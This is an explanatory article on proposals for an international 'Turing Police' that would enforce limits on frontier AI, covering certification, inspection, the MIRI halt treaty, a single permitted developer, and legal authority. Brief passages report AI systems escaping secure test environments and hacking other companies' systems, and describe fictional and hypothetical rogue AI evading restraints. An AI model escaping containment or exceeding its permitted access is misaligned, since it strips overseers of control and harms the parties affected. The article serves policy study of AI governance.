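# A "Turing Police" for AI: proposals for an international enforcement agency and the problems it would face

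## What is a "Turing Police" for AI?

A "Turing Police" for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international agency with the power to stop people from building or running AI systems beyond an agreed limit. No such agency exists as of December 2026. The name comes from William Gibson's science fiction novel *Neuromancer* (1984) and refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who described the modern computer in the abstract in 1936 and proposed a test in 1950 of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Lawyers, journalists and policy writers have since used the name for very different things, including an insurance scheme, a national defence effort and a set of American export controls.

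### The police in the novel

In Gibson's story, corporations own AI systems, and the Turing Registry keeps a registry number for each. One of these systems, Wintermute, runs on a mainframe in Berne. It has limited Swiss citizenship, but a family firm owns its hardware and software, and built-in restraints stop it from becoming more intelligent. It hires a hacker named Case, through a front man, to help remove the restraints. Another character tells Case that if an AI system starts to work out how to make itself smarter, "Turing'll wipe it."

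Three Turing agents arrest Case on Freeside, an orbital resort, for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". They have found him through ordinary detective work. He caught their attention after a back-street clinic repaired his nervous system by a method so new that its owner applied for seven patents. Later, a company Case had robbed checked its inventory for them. When Case asks whether they have jurisdiction on Freeside, one replies that the Registry's treaties "grant us a great deal of flexibility". They want him to testify in Geneva at Wintermute's trial and threaten to shoot him if he refuses. They also plan to erase a dead hacker's recorded personality with a pulse weapon.

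The fictional force can register an AI system, arrest its human helpers across borders and destroy the system itself. It still loses to Wintermute, which turns a light aircraft and a gardening robot on the three agents and kills them before they reach their ship. The character who describes the penalty also admits that he could not tell whether a move came from the owner or from the AI system acting by itself, and any real agency would have the same difficulty.

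### Later uses of the name

People began making the comparison again when fear of AI became a public subject. Rucker (2023), a novelist, reread the line about wiping an AI system and found it newly interesting now that "doomers" were very worried. A few months before the novel's fortieth anniversary in July 2024, ITPro's *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws* raised the practical objection that AI models run across many data centres, and in smaller versions on phones and laptops, so an agency would have no single computer to wipe. The article added that Europe was getting a law on AI but no "Turing cops" to enforce it.

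Others have meant something closer to an army. In *Does Australia need its own Turing Police?*, Roberts proposed that Australia prepare to defend itself against hostile AI, possibly with economic sanctions, operations by its signals intelligence agency and covert teams that target foreign data centres. This would involve one state acting against another without a common law between them. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) instead describes software "policing agents" that would monitor other AI systems in real time and intervene when their behaviour crossed a set threshold, probably under some form of transnational oversight.

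*Turing Police* (Pesce, 2026) is the most recent essay to use the name as its title. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had already released commercially. Within a week, at a closed meeting of the G7 group of rich democracies, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested a US-led coalition to govern the most capable models. Pesce takes the controls as the enforcement half of Gibson's Registry and the G7 proposals as the regulatory half. He expects models to fall into three tiers (unregulated, regulated and restricted), with one registry for models and another for their users. He also expects people to get around the tiers, because a "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools or lets it retry a task many times, can raise a modest model to the level of a regulated one, as can combining several models.

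Neither event produced an international police force, though. Export controls are one government's law, and Pesce forecasts that access will depend on whichever state asserts control over a given model and user. His essay describes several national forces that act in similar ways.

### Five functions

Much of the confusion over the name clears up once policing is split into its parts.

| Function | What it involves | In Gibson's novel |
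|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Setting limits on what people may build or run | Treaties and a ceiling on intelligence |
| Licensing | Deciding in advance who may do what the rules restrict | Registry numbers, though no explicit licences |
| Detecting | Finding out that someone has broken a rule | The patent trail and the company's inventory |
| Judging | Deciding whether a breach took place and what should follow | The planned trial in Geneva |
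| Coercing | Making a person, company or state comply, or pay for refusing | Arrest at gunpoint, the pulse weapon |

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) complain that the public tends to equate regulation with rules, even though writing rules is a small part of a process that starts with noticing a problem and continues through supervision to enforcement.

A standard-setter does little beyond making rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, adopts standards for air travel and leaves national authorities to apply them. An inspectorate checks whether others keep the rules and reports what it finds, but leaves punishment to someone else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works mainly in this way when it checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It reports a breach to its member states and the United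 Nations Security Council, which decide what to do. Only an enforcement agency, which can itself compel compliance or trigger penalties, deserves the word "police", and few proposals go that far. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) does propose such an agency, a treaty body that would monitor AI development and enforce bans on large-scale training, with sanctions or even the destruction of infrastructure as possible responses to a violation.

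Licensing can compel some compliance without enforcement officers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company cannot trade, and a ship cannot lawfully sail abroad, until it is registered. It proposes a similar rule for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Participating services would refuse any agent without a valid registration. However, the protection depends on the share of agents that are registered, which falls whenever somebody deploys unregistered ones.

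### How developers make and run a frontier model

How AI models are built and run affects which of these functions an agency could carry out. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random at the start of training. The developer's computers feed in a passage of text, compare the model's guess at the next word or word fragment (a "token") with the real one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on worked examples and on tasks where computers can score the result. The result of training is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

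Compute, the computing power for all this, comes in units of FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the first and longest stage is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

because each token costs about two operations per weight to produce the guess and four to work out the correction. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A specialised chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need nearly 2,900 years for that; 16,000 such chips need about two months. Training at this scale takes a large data centre and a great deal of electricity, which is why many proposals rest on a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a training run, seek approval for it or abandon it. Running the finished model is far cheaper. One server with eight or so high-end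 chips can hold a copy of this size and answer questions with it.

The chips come from very few firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those that AI developers buy. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones. To print the finest circuit patterns, it needs machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. A new factory costs tens of billions of dollars and requires know-how that takes decades to build, so few competitors have kept pace. Governments can use this concentration. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a regulator could withhold chips to enforce a rule. It also discusses enforcement through mechanisms in the hardware, but calls them "highly speculative" and says that ordinary methods would have to accompany them.

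Weights are much harder to control than chips. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would a missing centrifuge. Police who recover the copy cannot be sure it was the only one. With an open-weight model, no theft is needed, because the developer has published the file for anyone to download. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, noted that digital copies are "perfectly indistinguishable" from the original, so an inspection of code will not always reveal where it came from. Gibson's agents can plan to destroy a recorded personality with one pulse because it is stored on a single cartridge. A copied model still needs chips to run, which gives an agency some control over its use.

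### The harms in view

Advocates of an agency worry about three broad dangers. One is misuse, in which people use a working system to cause harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists wide-scale cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda until very few people hold power.

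Another risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. Such a system is called a rogue AI. The greatest worry is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, says that no country has an interest in building something that could wipe out humanity. Smaller failures have already happened. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, traces the current public debate to revelations that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their secure test environments and hacked into other companies' systems.

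The remaining danger is a race between states. Erdélyi and Goldsmith warn that competition for the lead encourages developers and governments to cut corners on safety. Roberts, following the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, says nobody wants to slow down alone because a country that stops hands the advantage to its rivals. The draft treaty adds that AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence could tempt a state to strike first.

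An agency would have to focus on a different group for each of these dangers. To prevent misuse, it would have to watch users, who number more than a billion. To prevent loss of control, it would have to watch a few developers, and do so before a model is finished. To calm a race, it would have to convince each government that the others are keeping the agreement, which takes credible evidence as much as force.

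### The idea up to 2023

The first "Turing Registry" proposed outside fiction was a commercial scheme. Karnow, a technology lawyer and former federal prosecutor, took the name from the novel in 1996. He expected networks of intelligent programs to cause accidents that no court could trace to a culprit. Developers would submit a program to his Registry, which would estimate the risk, charge a premium that rose with the program's intelligence, and insert an encrypted certificate. Airlines or hotels would admit only certified programs to their systems, and this exclusion would be the scheme's only sanction. The Registry would compensate victims of accidents involving certified programs, regardless of fault.

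Erdélyi and Goldsmith, a legal scholar in New Zealand and a computer scientist in Kentucky, first proposed an intergovernmental regulator in 2018, provisionally named the International Artificial Intelligence Organization. In a revised 2020 paper, they consider how strong it should be. States tend to accept binding law and a powerful central body where cheating is likely and hard to detect, but prefer loose, non-binding arrangements where the subject is new, opinions differ and speed matters. AI fits both descriptions. They think strong oversight and enforcement will probably be indispensable in the long run, because the shifts in power between countries give each a motive to cheat. But those shifts also affect national security, where states are least willing to hand over authority. They therefore recommend an informal body, based in a neutral country, that issues guidelines and standards,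 and leave open whether it should ever become a stronger one. By 2020 they also accepted that an existing organisation might do the job.

Proposals multiplied in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In *The Economist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, supported by governments, companies and universities. According to The Decoder, they pointed to both the IAEA, which has inspection rights, and the milder aviation body, which advises states. Neither of these agencies, an inspectorate and a standard-setter, is a police force.

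On 16 May 2023, Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman suggested a new US body to license AI "above a certain threshold", which drew both praise and scorn (AIwire, *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response*, 2023). He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself to outside computers (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*).

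Six days later, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It said the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a threshold of capability or compute. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy a system, and set security requirements. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects. Companies could begin adopting its requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Weaker models would not need licences or audits, and each country would decide what an AI may say. The post covers rules and detection in some detail, but not who would judge disputes or what would happen to a government that refused to admit inspectors.

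The comparison drew criticism within weeks, including from Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Others asked for much less. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (July 2023) that a government should start by collecting basic information about the largest models, since the public could not see who was responsible for them.

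## What agencies have been proposed, and how would they work?

Since OpenAI's 2023 post, several groups of researchers have worked out in more detail how an international agency might judge and punish a breach. One design would certify countries, and another would inspect data centres and the companies that use them. A much stricter one would stop the most advanced AI work everywhere. The most centralised design would allow only a single international body to do that work.

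### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states. Most of the group worked at universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft. Their scheme covers only civilian AI, which they define as everything except systems that a state builds under its own authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They started with civilian AI because private companies do most frontier development and they expected military arms control to take much longer.

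The Organization would judge each state on whether its laws include the international standards and whether its regulator can enforce them in practice. The second test comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that grades countries on their controls against money laundering. It assesses 11 practical outcomes as well as each country's laws, and puts weak performers on public "black" and "grey" lists.

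In Trager and colleagues' version, the national regulator in each certified state would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model above a certain size (they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP), and would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator in advance. A company that trains such models would also need its own licence, which would depend on its security and record. The operator of a data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed customers. National regulators would check on licence holders and punish offenders, while the Organization checked on the regulators. A small country without the staff for this could ask the Organization to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose penalties itself.

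The main reason for certifying countries is secrecy. To judge whether a frontier model is safe, an inspector may need to know how the company built it, and an inspector from a rival country could take that knowledge home. Some states are thought to have learned nuclear secrets this way through the IAEA. If American officials inspect American companies and Chinese officials inspect Chinese ones, less leaks out. National regulators can also respond at once, whereas politics slows the cases that the IAEA refers to the Security Council.

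Some of the secrecy problem returns when the Organization writes its standards. The right compute threshold depends on how efficient the best training methods are, and leading companies guard that information. Trager and colleagues suggest that the Organization could limit such information to very few readers, as the IAEA does with material from intelligence services. They also suggest that it could adopt a state's recommended standard without being told the technical reasons for it. They expect these measures to help but not to solve the problem.

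Penalties would come through trade, in three steps:

1. Participating states ban imports that embody AI from uncertified states. An AI product could enter only if every country in its supply chain held a certificate. The ban would reach a car or a drug as well as a chatbot if its makers had used a model from an uncertified country to develop it.
2. The same states refuse to export specialised chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states.
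3. After some lead time, a state must have both bans in its own law in order to hold a certificate at all.

Aviation already works roughly like the first step. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it never grounds a plane itself. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Goods that embody AI are harder to stop than planes because a customs officer cannot tell from a car which model its engineers used. The ban would have to rely on declarations by manufacturers and penalties for lying. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need to improve.

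The third step is the most original part of the design, and it is meant to reverse a familiar problem with sanctions. A government that punishes a rule-breaker bears the whole cost of the lost trade, while every other country shares the benefit. Each government therefore prefers to let the others do it, and penalties tend to be weak. Suppose, for illustration, that a country sells $2 billion of AI goods a year to a state that has just lost its certificate, and $50 billion to certified states. Under an ordinary sanctions agreement, it keeps the $2 billion in sales by quietly continuing to trade. Under the third step, it would lose its own certificate for doing so, and with it the $50 billion, so enforcing the penalty is cheaper. A government that wants to spare the offender must persuade the other members to change the rules, so the difficulty of getting many governments to act together helps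 keep the penalty in place.

The result changes if the offender is a very large market. A country that sells $50 billion to the United States and $20 billion to everyone else would rather lose its certificate than its American customers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow until members weakened the rule or the scheme collapsed. They also expect the strict version to need more political will at the start than a version that only asks states to pass the bans. To support using trade, they cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but those with trade or finance provisions did better. That is encouraging, though part of the reason may be that governments are readier to attach trade penalties to agreements they already mean to keep.

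The proposal is less definite about who would run the Organization. It could be a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit body or a partnership between governments and private groups. Its board might reserve some seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries at any given time, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. Other seats might go to states without frontier companies and to technical and civil-society experts. The major powers agreed that other countries should not get nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to govern. They have no comparable agreement on AI, so Trager and colleagues allow for a small group of states to start the Organization and admit others later.

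A state could hold a certificate for its companies while its army trained AI systems without restriction. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) address this gap in a later paper, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, arguing that market access can help to govern civilian systems but would not stop a military race. If the race between states is the main danger, certification would do little to reduce it.

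### Inspecting facilities

An agency modelled on the IAEA would examine companies and data centres directly. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has proposed an International AI Agency of this kind, and the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a version backed by a separate treaty. Belfield's agency would develop safety standards, monitor compliance with them, and spread the benefits of frontier AI. The third task follows the IAEA's statute, which requires it to promote peaceful nuclear energy as well as guard against military use. Spreading the benefits of AI might mean help with skills and computing facilities, and would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join.

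The Agency would grow out of work that governments had already begun. Belfield sets out five phases:

- National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, evaluate a new generation of frontier systems.
- The institutes set up ways to share data and carry out tests together.
- Governments use their regular AI summits to turn the institutes' best practice into common standards.
- The Agency begins to monitor whether states and companies keep to these standards.
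- Inspectors try out visits to data centres.

Monitoring would start by checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised and that independent tests supported them. Inspectors would begin visiting sites much later, and only the largest ones, where they might check a random selection of chips for signs of tampering. Belfield accepts this slow pace because the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree on its own inspection model until the early 1970s. National regulators might eventually require approval before a frontier training run, but the international agency would not have that power.

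Belfield thinks the most likely members are the United States and its allies, without China. He expects China to be left out because of the general hostility between the two powers, China's objections to American chip controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. He acknowledges that a rival outside the system could undercut its safety rules.

An agency with these powers would be an inspectorate, and its penalties would come from what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that have not accepted IAEA safeguards. Under the chips agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the Agency had not found compliant. A state that later met the standards could buy them again.

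Governments would build the chips agreement on existing export controls, in phases. They would first give each advanced chip an identity number and keep a register of owners. Belfield thinks reports from only six companies might be enough for the register at the start. Next, each seller would become responsible for a chip until it reached the next registered holder. Chips might then have to carry security features, such as a component that slows the chip or shuts it down unless an outside party keeps renewing its permission to run. Exports would depend on the Agency's findings only in the last phase.

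This plan needs very few participants. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. The countries that matter are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. A buyer could not evade them for long by stockpiling, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

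Critics have objected that the comparison with uranium fails because AI is intangible. Belfield agrees that a finished model is intangible but says that training is not. On the trend he describes, the largest training run in 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, and the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips. Another objection is that governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, whereas they agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that the safety institutes' tests will supply the evidence.

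The reply about physical resources is strong for training models but much weaker for running them. A state that has already obtained a capable model can run it on chips it owns, whatever exporters do. Belfield also says his case depends on frontier AI continuing to need ever more computing power. If better methods let developers train strong models with far less, or spread the work across many small sites, withholding chips would achieve little.

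The agreement would also permanently divide countries that may buy the best chips from those that may not. Belfield expects states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent this. He argues that the plan is not hostile to China, since current controls cut China off, while the agreement would let it regain access through verified good conduct. But he expects China to remain outside the Agency that would verify this, so the offer may be of little value to China.

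### Enforcing a halt

Certificates and inspections both depend on somebody being able to write a standard for building very powerful AI safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, thinks nobody can, including regulators and international standards bodies. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would therefore stop the work, possibly for decades. It would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence.

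MIRI wants the halt to be global because it estimates that a partial one would gain very little time. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

#### Who decides

All parties to the treaty would form a coalition run by an Executive Council, which would begin with two members, the United States and China. The Council could admit others later. Every positive decision would need both members' consent. They would set policy, pay for the regular budget, approve short-notice inspections of suspected sites and appoint a Director-General for four years. They could also amend the treaty by mutual agreement, while other states could only recommend changes. MIRI argues that the arrangement reflects where power over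 AI lies and that a small Council can adapt the rules quickly.

The Director-General would head a Coalition Technical Body, with divisions for tracking chips, checking how people use them and controlling research. Either Council member could veto its decisions. In urgent cases, the Director-General could change the compute limits or the boundaries of forbidden research at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

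#### What it could order

The Technical Body would have direct power over training. The treaty defines a middle range of training runs, below those it bans, that developers would have to report in advance, with all their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing before it started. If a model showed worrying abilities during training, the Technical Body could order the developer to pause. It could also authorise exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Owners would have to keep all but small groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

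Unlike the other designs here, the treaty would also restrict research. Each state would have to prohibit any work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, or on better AI chips, that the Technical Body classed as banned, and would need a national agency to penalise offenders. MIRI calls this regrettable but sees no alternative. It cites an estimate that better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Developers would have to report training runs starting at a hundredth of the computing power at which runs are banned. At the estimated rate, a little over four years of progress (3⁴·² ≈ 100) would let someone build a system as capable as a banned one without having to report it.

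#### How a dispute would escalate

A party that suspected another of a secret training run would notify the suspected government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the complaining state could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site at short notice. Once the Council approved, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. No country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year unless the Council changed the limit.

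If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage a project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in an emergency, states would first have to try other means, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

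A state that took a Protective Action would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the action to gain territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. States outside the treaty could also face Protective Actions, as could states that withdrew from it. A withdrawing state would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. MIRI argues that open rules like these deter cheating better than the unspoken threats behind most arms control, and make abuse easier to identify.

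The need for consensus weakens enforcement against the Council's own members, where it matters most, because either could block an inspection of its own sites, a finding against itself or an adverse review of its own air strike. The MIRI draft compensates by requiring the Technical Body to pass everything it learns to both governments, and by letting a state with credible evidence take Protective Action without waiting for the Council. Both governments would also run their own intelligence operations. The agency would therefore mostly supply information to the United States and China, which would rely on their own threats to keep each other in line. For every other country, it would come close to a police force jointly commanded by those two governments.

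#### Getting there, and the objections

MIRI accepts that no political will for the treaty existed when it published the draft. It describes a path in stages, which it presents as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

- The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They begin to track chips.
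- They set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year and give notice of large training runs.
- They negotiate limits, test methods of checking them on each other and bring in more countries.
- The full treaty takes effect.
- Governments and researchers use the time to work on safety and on the social effects of superintelligence, and eventually allow its development.

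MIRI also concedes that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and ending the American lead in AI, and that it would expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. It considers having no treaty worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might hold far more power than any inspector.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that limits on development can increase the incentive to cheat. Without limits, one developer might pull so far ahead that the others give up and the race slows. A cap keeps several competitors close together just below the limit, where each has the most to gain by cheating. The MIRI design has this weakness because it leaves existing chips in use, and MIRI admits that a state that broke the treaty could move fast. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more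 to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. The treaty therefore depends on other states noticing a violation and stopping it in whatever time the existing chips allow.

### A single permitted developer

In 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by an American government committee, proposed an international authority that would itself control dangerous atomic energy activities, starting with uranium and thorium mines. The report rejected "inspection and similar police-like methods" on the grounds that national rivalries would defeat any system in which states kept dangerous facilities and inspectors merely watched them. Governments never put the plan into effect.

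Emery-Xu and colleagues ask whether a similar body could govern AI, and call the idea an International Monopoly. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, also rests on a single permitted developer. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across all kinds of mental work.)

The international body would maintain its monopoly by controlling something every developer needs. For atomic energy this was ore, and for AI it would probably be advanced chips. The body would take control of the chip supply chains, monitor where the chips went and perhaps keep its training methods secret. Companies and universities could still write code and analyse data, but no one could build the most powerful systems without the body's involvement. An international agreement would govern the body, and all nations would share the benefits, subject to certain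 rules.

This arrangement makes detection simpler. Under the MIRI treaty, inspectors at every large data centre must work out whether the chips are doing permitted or forbidden work. Under a monopoly, no state or company should have enough chips for the forbidden work, so inspectors mainly need to know where the chips are. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the monopoly's size might discourage competitors. If frontier AI keeps benefiting from scale, partners as rich as the United States and the European Union might pool their resources and get so far ahead that no other power could catch up.

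The obvious danger is the concentration of power. The organisation might use its AI to dominate its members, or a few states might capture it and shut the others out. Countries in the Global South would have particular reason to be wary. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss two safeguards. Several major powers could each hold a cryptographic key, so that every training run would need the consent of all of them. Or members could put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, so that any major power could destroy them if the organisation became a threat. The second safeguard would also let a single aggrieved government destroy the shared project.

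A monopoly on the best AI might not be enough. If much weaker systems can help a small group make biological weapons, someone would still have to monitor the users of those systems worldwide, and the monopoly would do little to reduce inspections. Progress in training methods is also a problem because it steadily reduces the number of chips a secret competitor needs.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to choose between the monopoly, a system of verified limits and a simpler non-proliferation regime that keeps the technology among a few powers. They take the monopoly seriously because they found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That history suggests MIRI's treaty would be hard to get accepted, but a monopoly would hardly be easier, since it would require the same powers to give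 up the technology itself.

Belfield proposes a smaller version, a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together. It would begin with a pilot project, expand if that went well, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that only the richest companies and states will soon be able to afford such runs anyway, and that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single government. But until it secured agreements with adversaries, the partnership would have a monopoly only within the alliance, and the race with China could continue.

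### Which of these would be police?

None of the designs gives the agency armed officers, but an enforcement agency can do without them if it can trigger penalties. The certification Organization can do so if states must enforce the trade bans to keep their own certificates, because losing a certificate then leads to penalties without each government having to decide again. If enforcement is optional, the Organization can inspect and exert influence but cannot trigger penalties. Belfield's Agency can trigger them only once the chips agreement is in force. MIRI's agency comes closest to Gibson's Turing Police because it can halt a training run and order a state to surrender hardware, although it could do neither to the United States or China against their will. A monopoly would own the dangerous technology but would still need a way to stop a state that built its own.

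| Function | Certifying countries (Trager and colleagues) | Inspecting facilities (Belfield) | Enforcing a halt (MIRI) | A single developer (Emery-Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The Organization, with national regulators | Governments and the Agency | The Council and the Technical Body | An international agreement |
| Licensing | States license companies; the Organization certifies states | National regulators | American and Chinese inspectors approve mid-sized training runs | No licences for rival developers |
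| Detecting | Audits of national regulators | Remote monitoring, later visits | Chip tracking, inspections and members' intelligence services | Chip tracking |
| Judging | The Organization grants or withdraws certificates | The Agency decides whether a state complies | The Council, by consensus | Left open |
| Coercing | Members close their markets and withhold chips | Exporting states withhold chips | Orders to halt training or surrender hardware; members impose sanctions or use force | Control of the chip supply |
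| Police? | Yes, if members must enforce | Only with the chips agreement | Yes, except against the United States and China | No, unless members also give it power over states that defy it |

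## Where would its legal authority come from?

An international agency has only the powers that states give it. There is no world parliament that could create a Turing Police and order governments to obey it. Chesterman explains in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) that international law generally leaves a state free to act unless it has agreed to a restriction. States agree to restrictions by joining a treaty or through a general practice that they come to accept as law.

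General practice already gives states a modest duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not harm other countries, and to warn those countries if something goes wrong. Chesterman thinks this duty would extend even to a general AI that could seize military equipment. But a state that has taken reasonable care is not responsible for what a rogue company or individual does, and the duty gives nobody else the right to inspect a data centre or stop a training run. An agency would have to get those powers from a treaty, a UN Security Council decision, or national laws that many countries pass in parallel.

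### Treaties

Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that hasn't joined it unless that state consents. A country that refused to join would therefore remain legally free to train any AI system it liked, even if every other country had joined.

MIRI tries to address this in another version of its treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The draft justifies attacks on an outsider's AI facilities by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. This argument is legally weak because Article 51 covers self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not one, although some lawyers would also allow force against an imminent attack. The members' promise not to retaliate would not bind an outsider, and the Charter forbids the use of force against one.

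Taiwan would pose a particular problem because it makes most advanced chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying the three-way agreement with the United States under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

Members can usually leave a treaty as well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that under the Vienna Convention, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally has to stay, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can also cite a change in circumstances as grounds for leaving, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks this argument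 might succeed if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

Negotiators could therefore write an AI treaty that nobody may leave. But fewer governments would sign it, particularly since their views on AI may change faster than their views on most subjects. Arms control treaties commonly let a state withdraw, after a period of notice, if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, while MIRI's treaty requires a year. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members would want to be free to respond before an outsider finished one. A long notice period protects the other members from a state that leaves, but it also keeps every member bound for longer when the threat comes from outside the treaty.

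Governments may also disagree about whether a state has left a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but according to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

### The Security Council

The Security Council can bind a state that has not agreed to a particular decision, because all UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII. To use them, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order members to cut trade and communications with a state, and can authorise military action if it considers such measures inadequate. The Charter normally bars the UN from intervening in a country's domestic affairs, but it makes an exception for Chapter VII enforcement, so a government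 could not use that rule to exempt its data centres.

The Council can also create new bodies and require states to pass laws. After the 1991 Gulf War, it set up a commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could in principle order all countries to outlaw certain AI training runs and send inspectors to check, without waiting for a new treaty. Chesterman accepts that an AI emergency could justify action by the Council. A permanent licensing system for ordinary commercial models would be harder to describe as a response to a threat to the peace.

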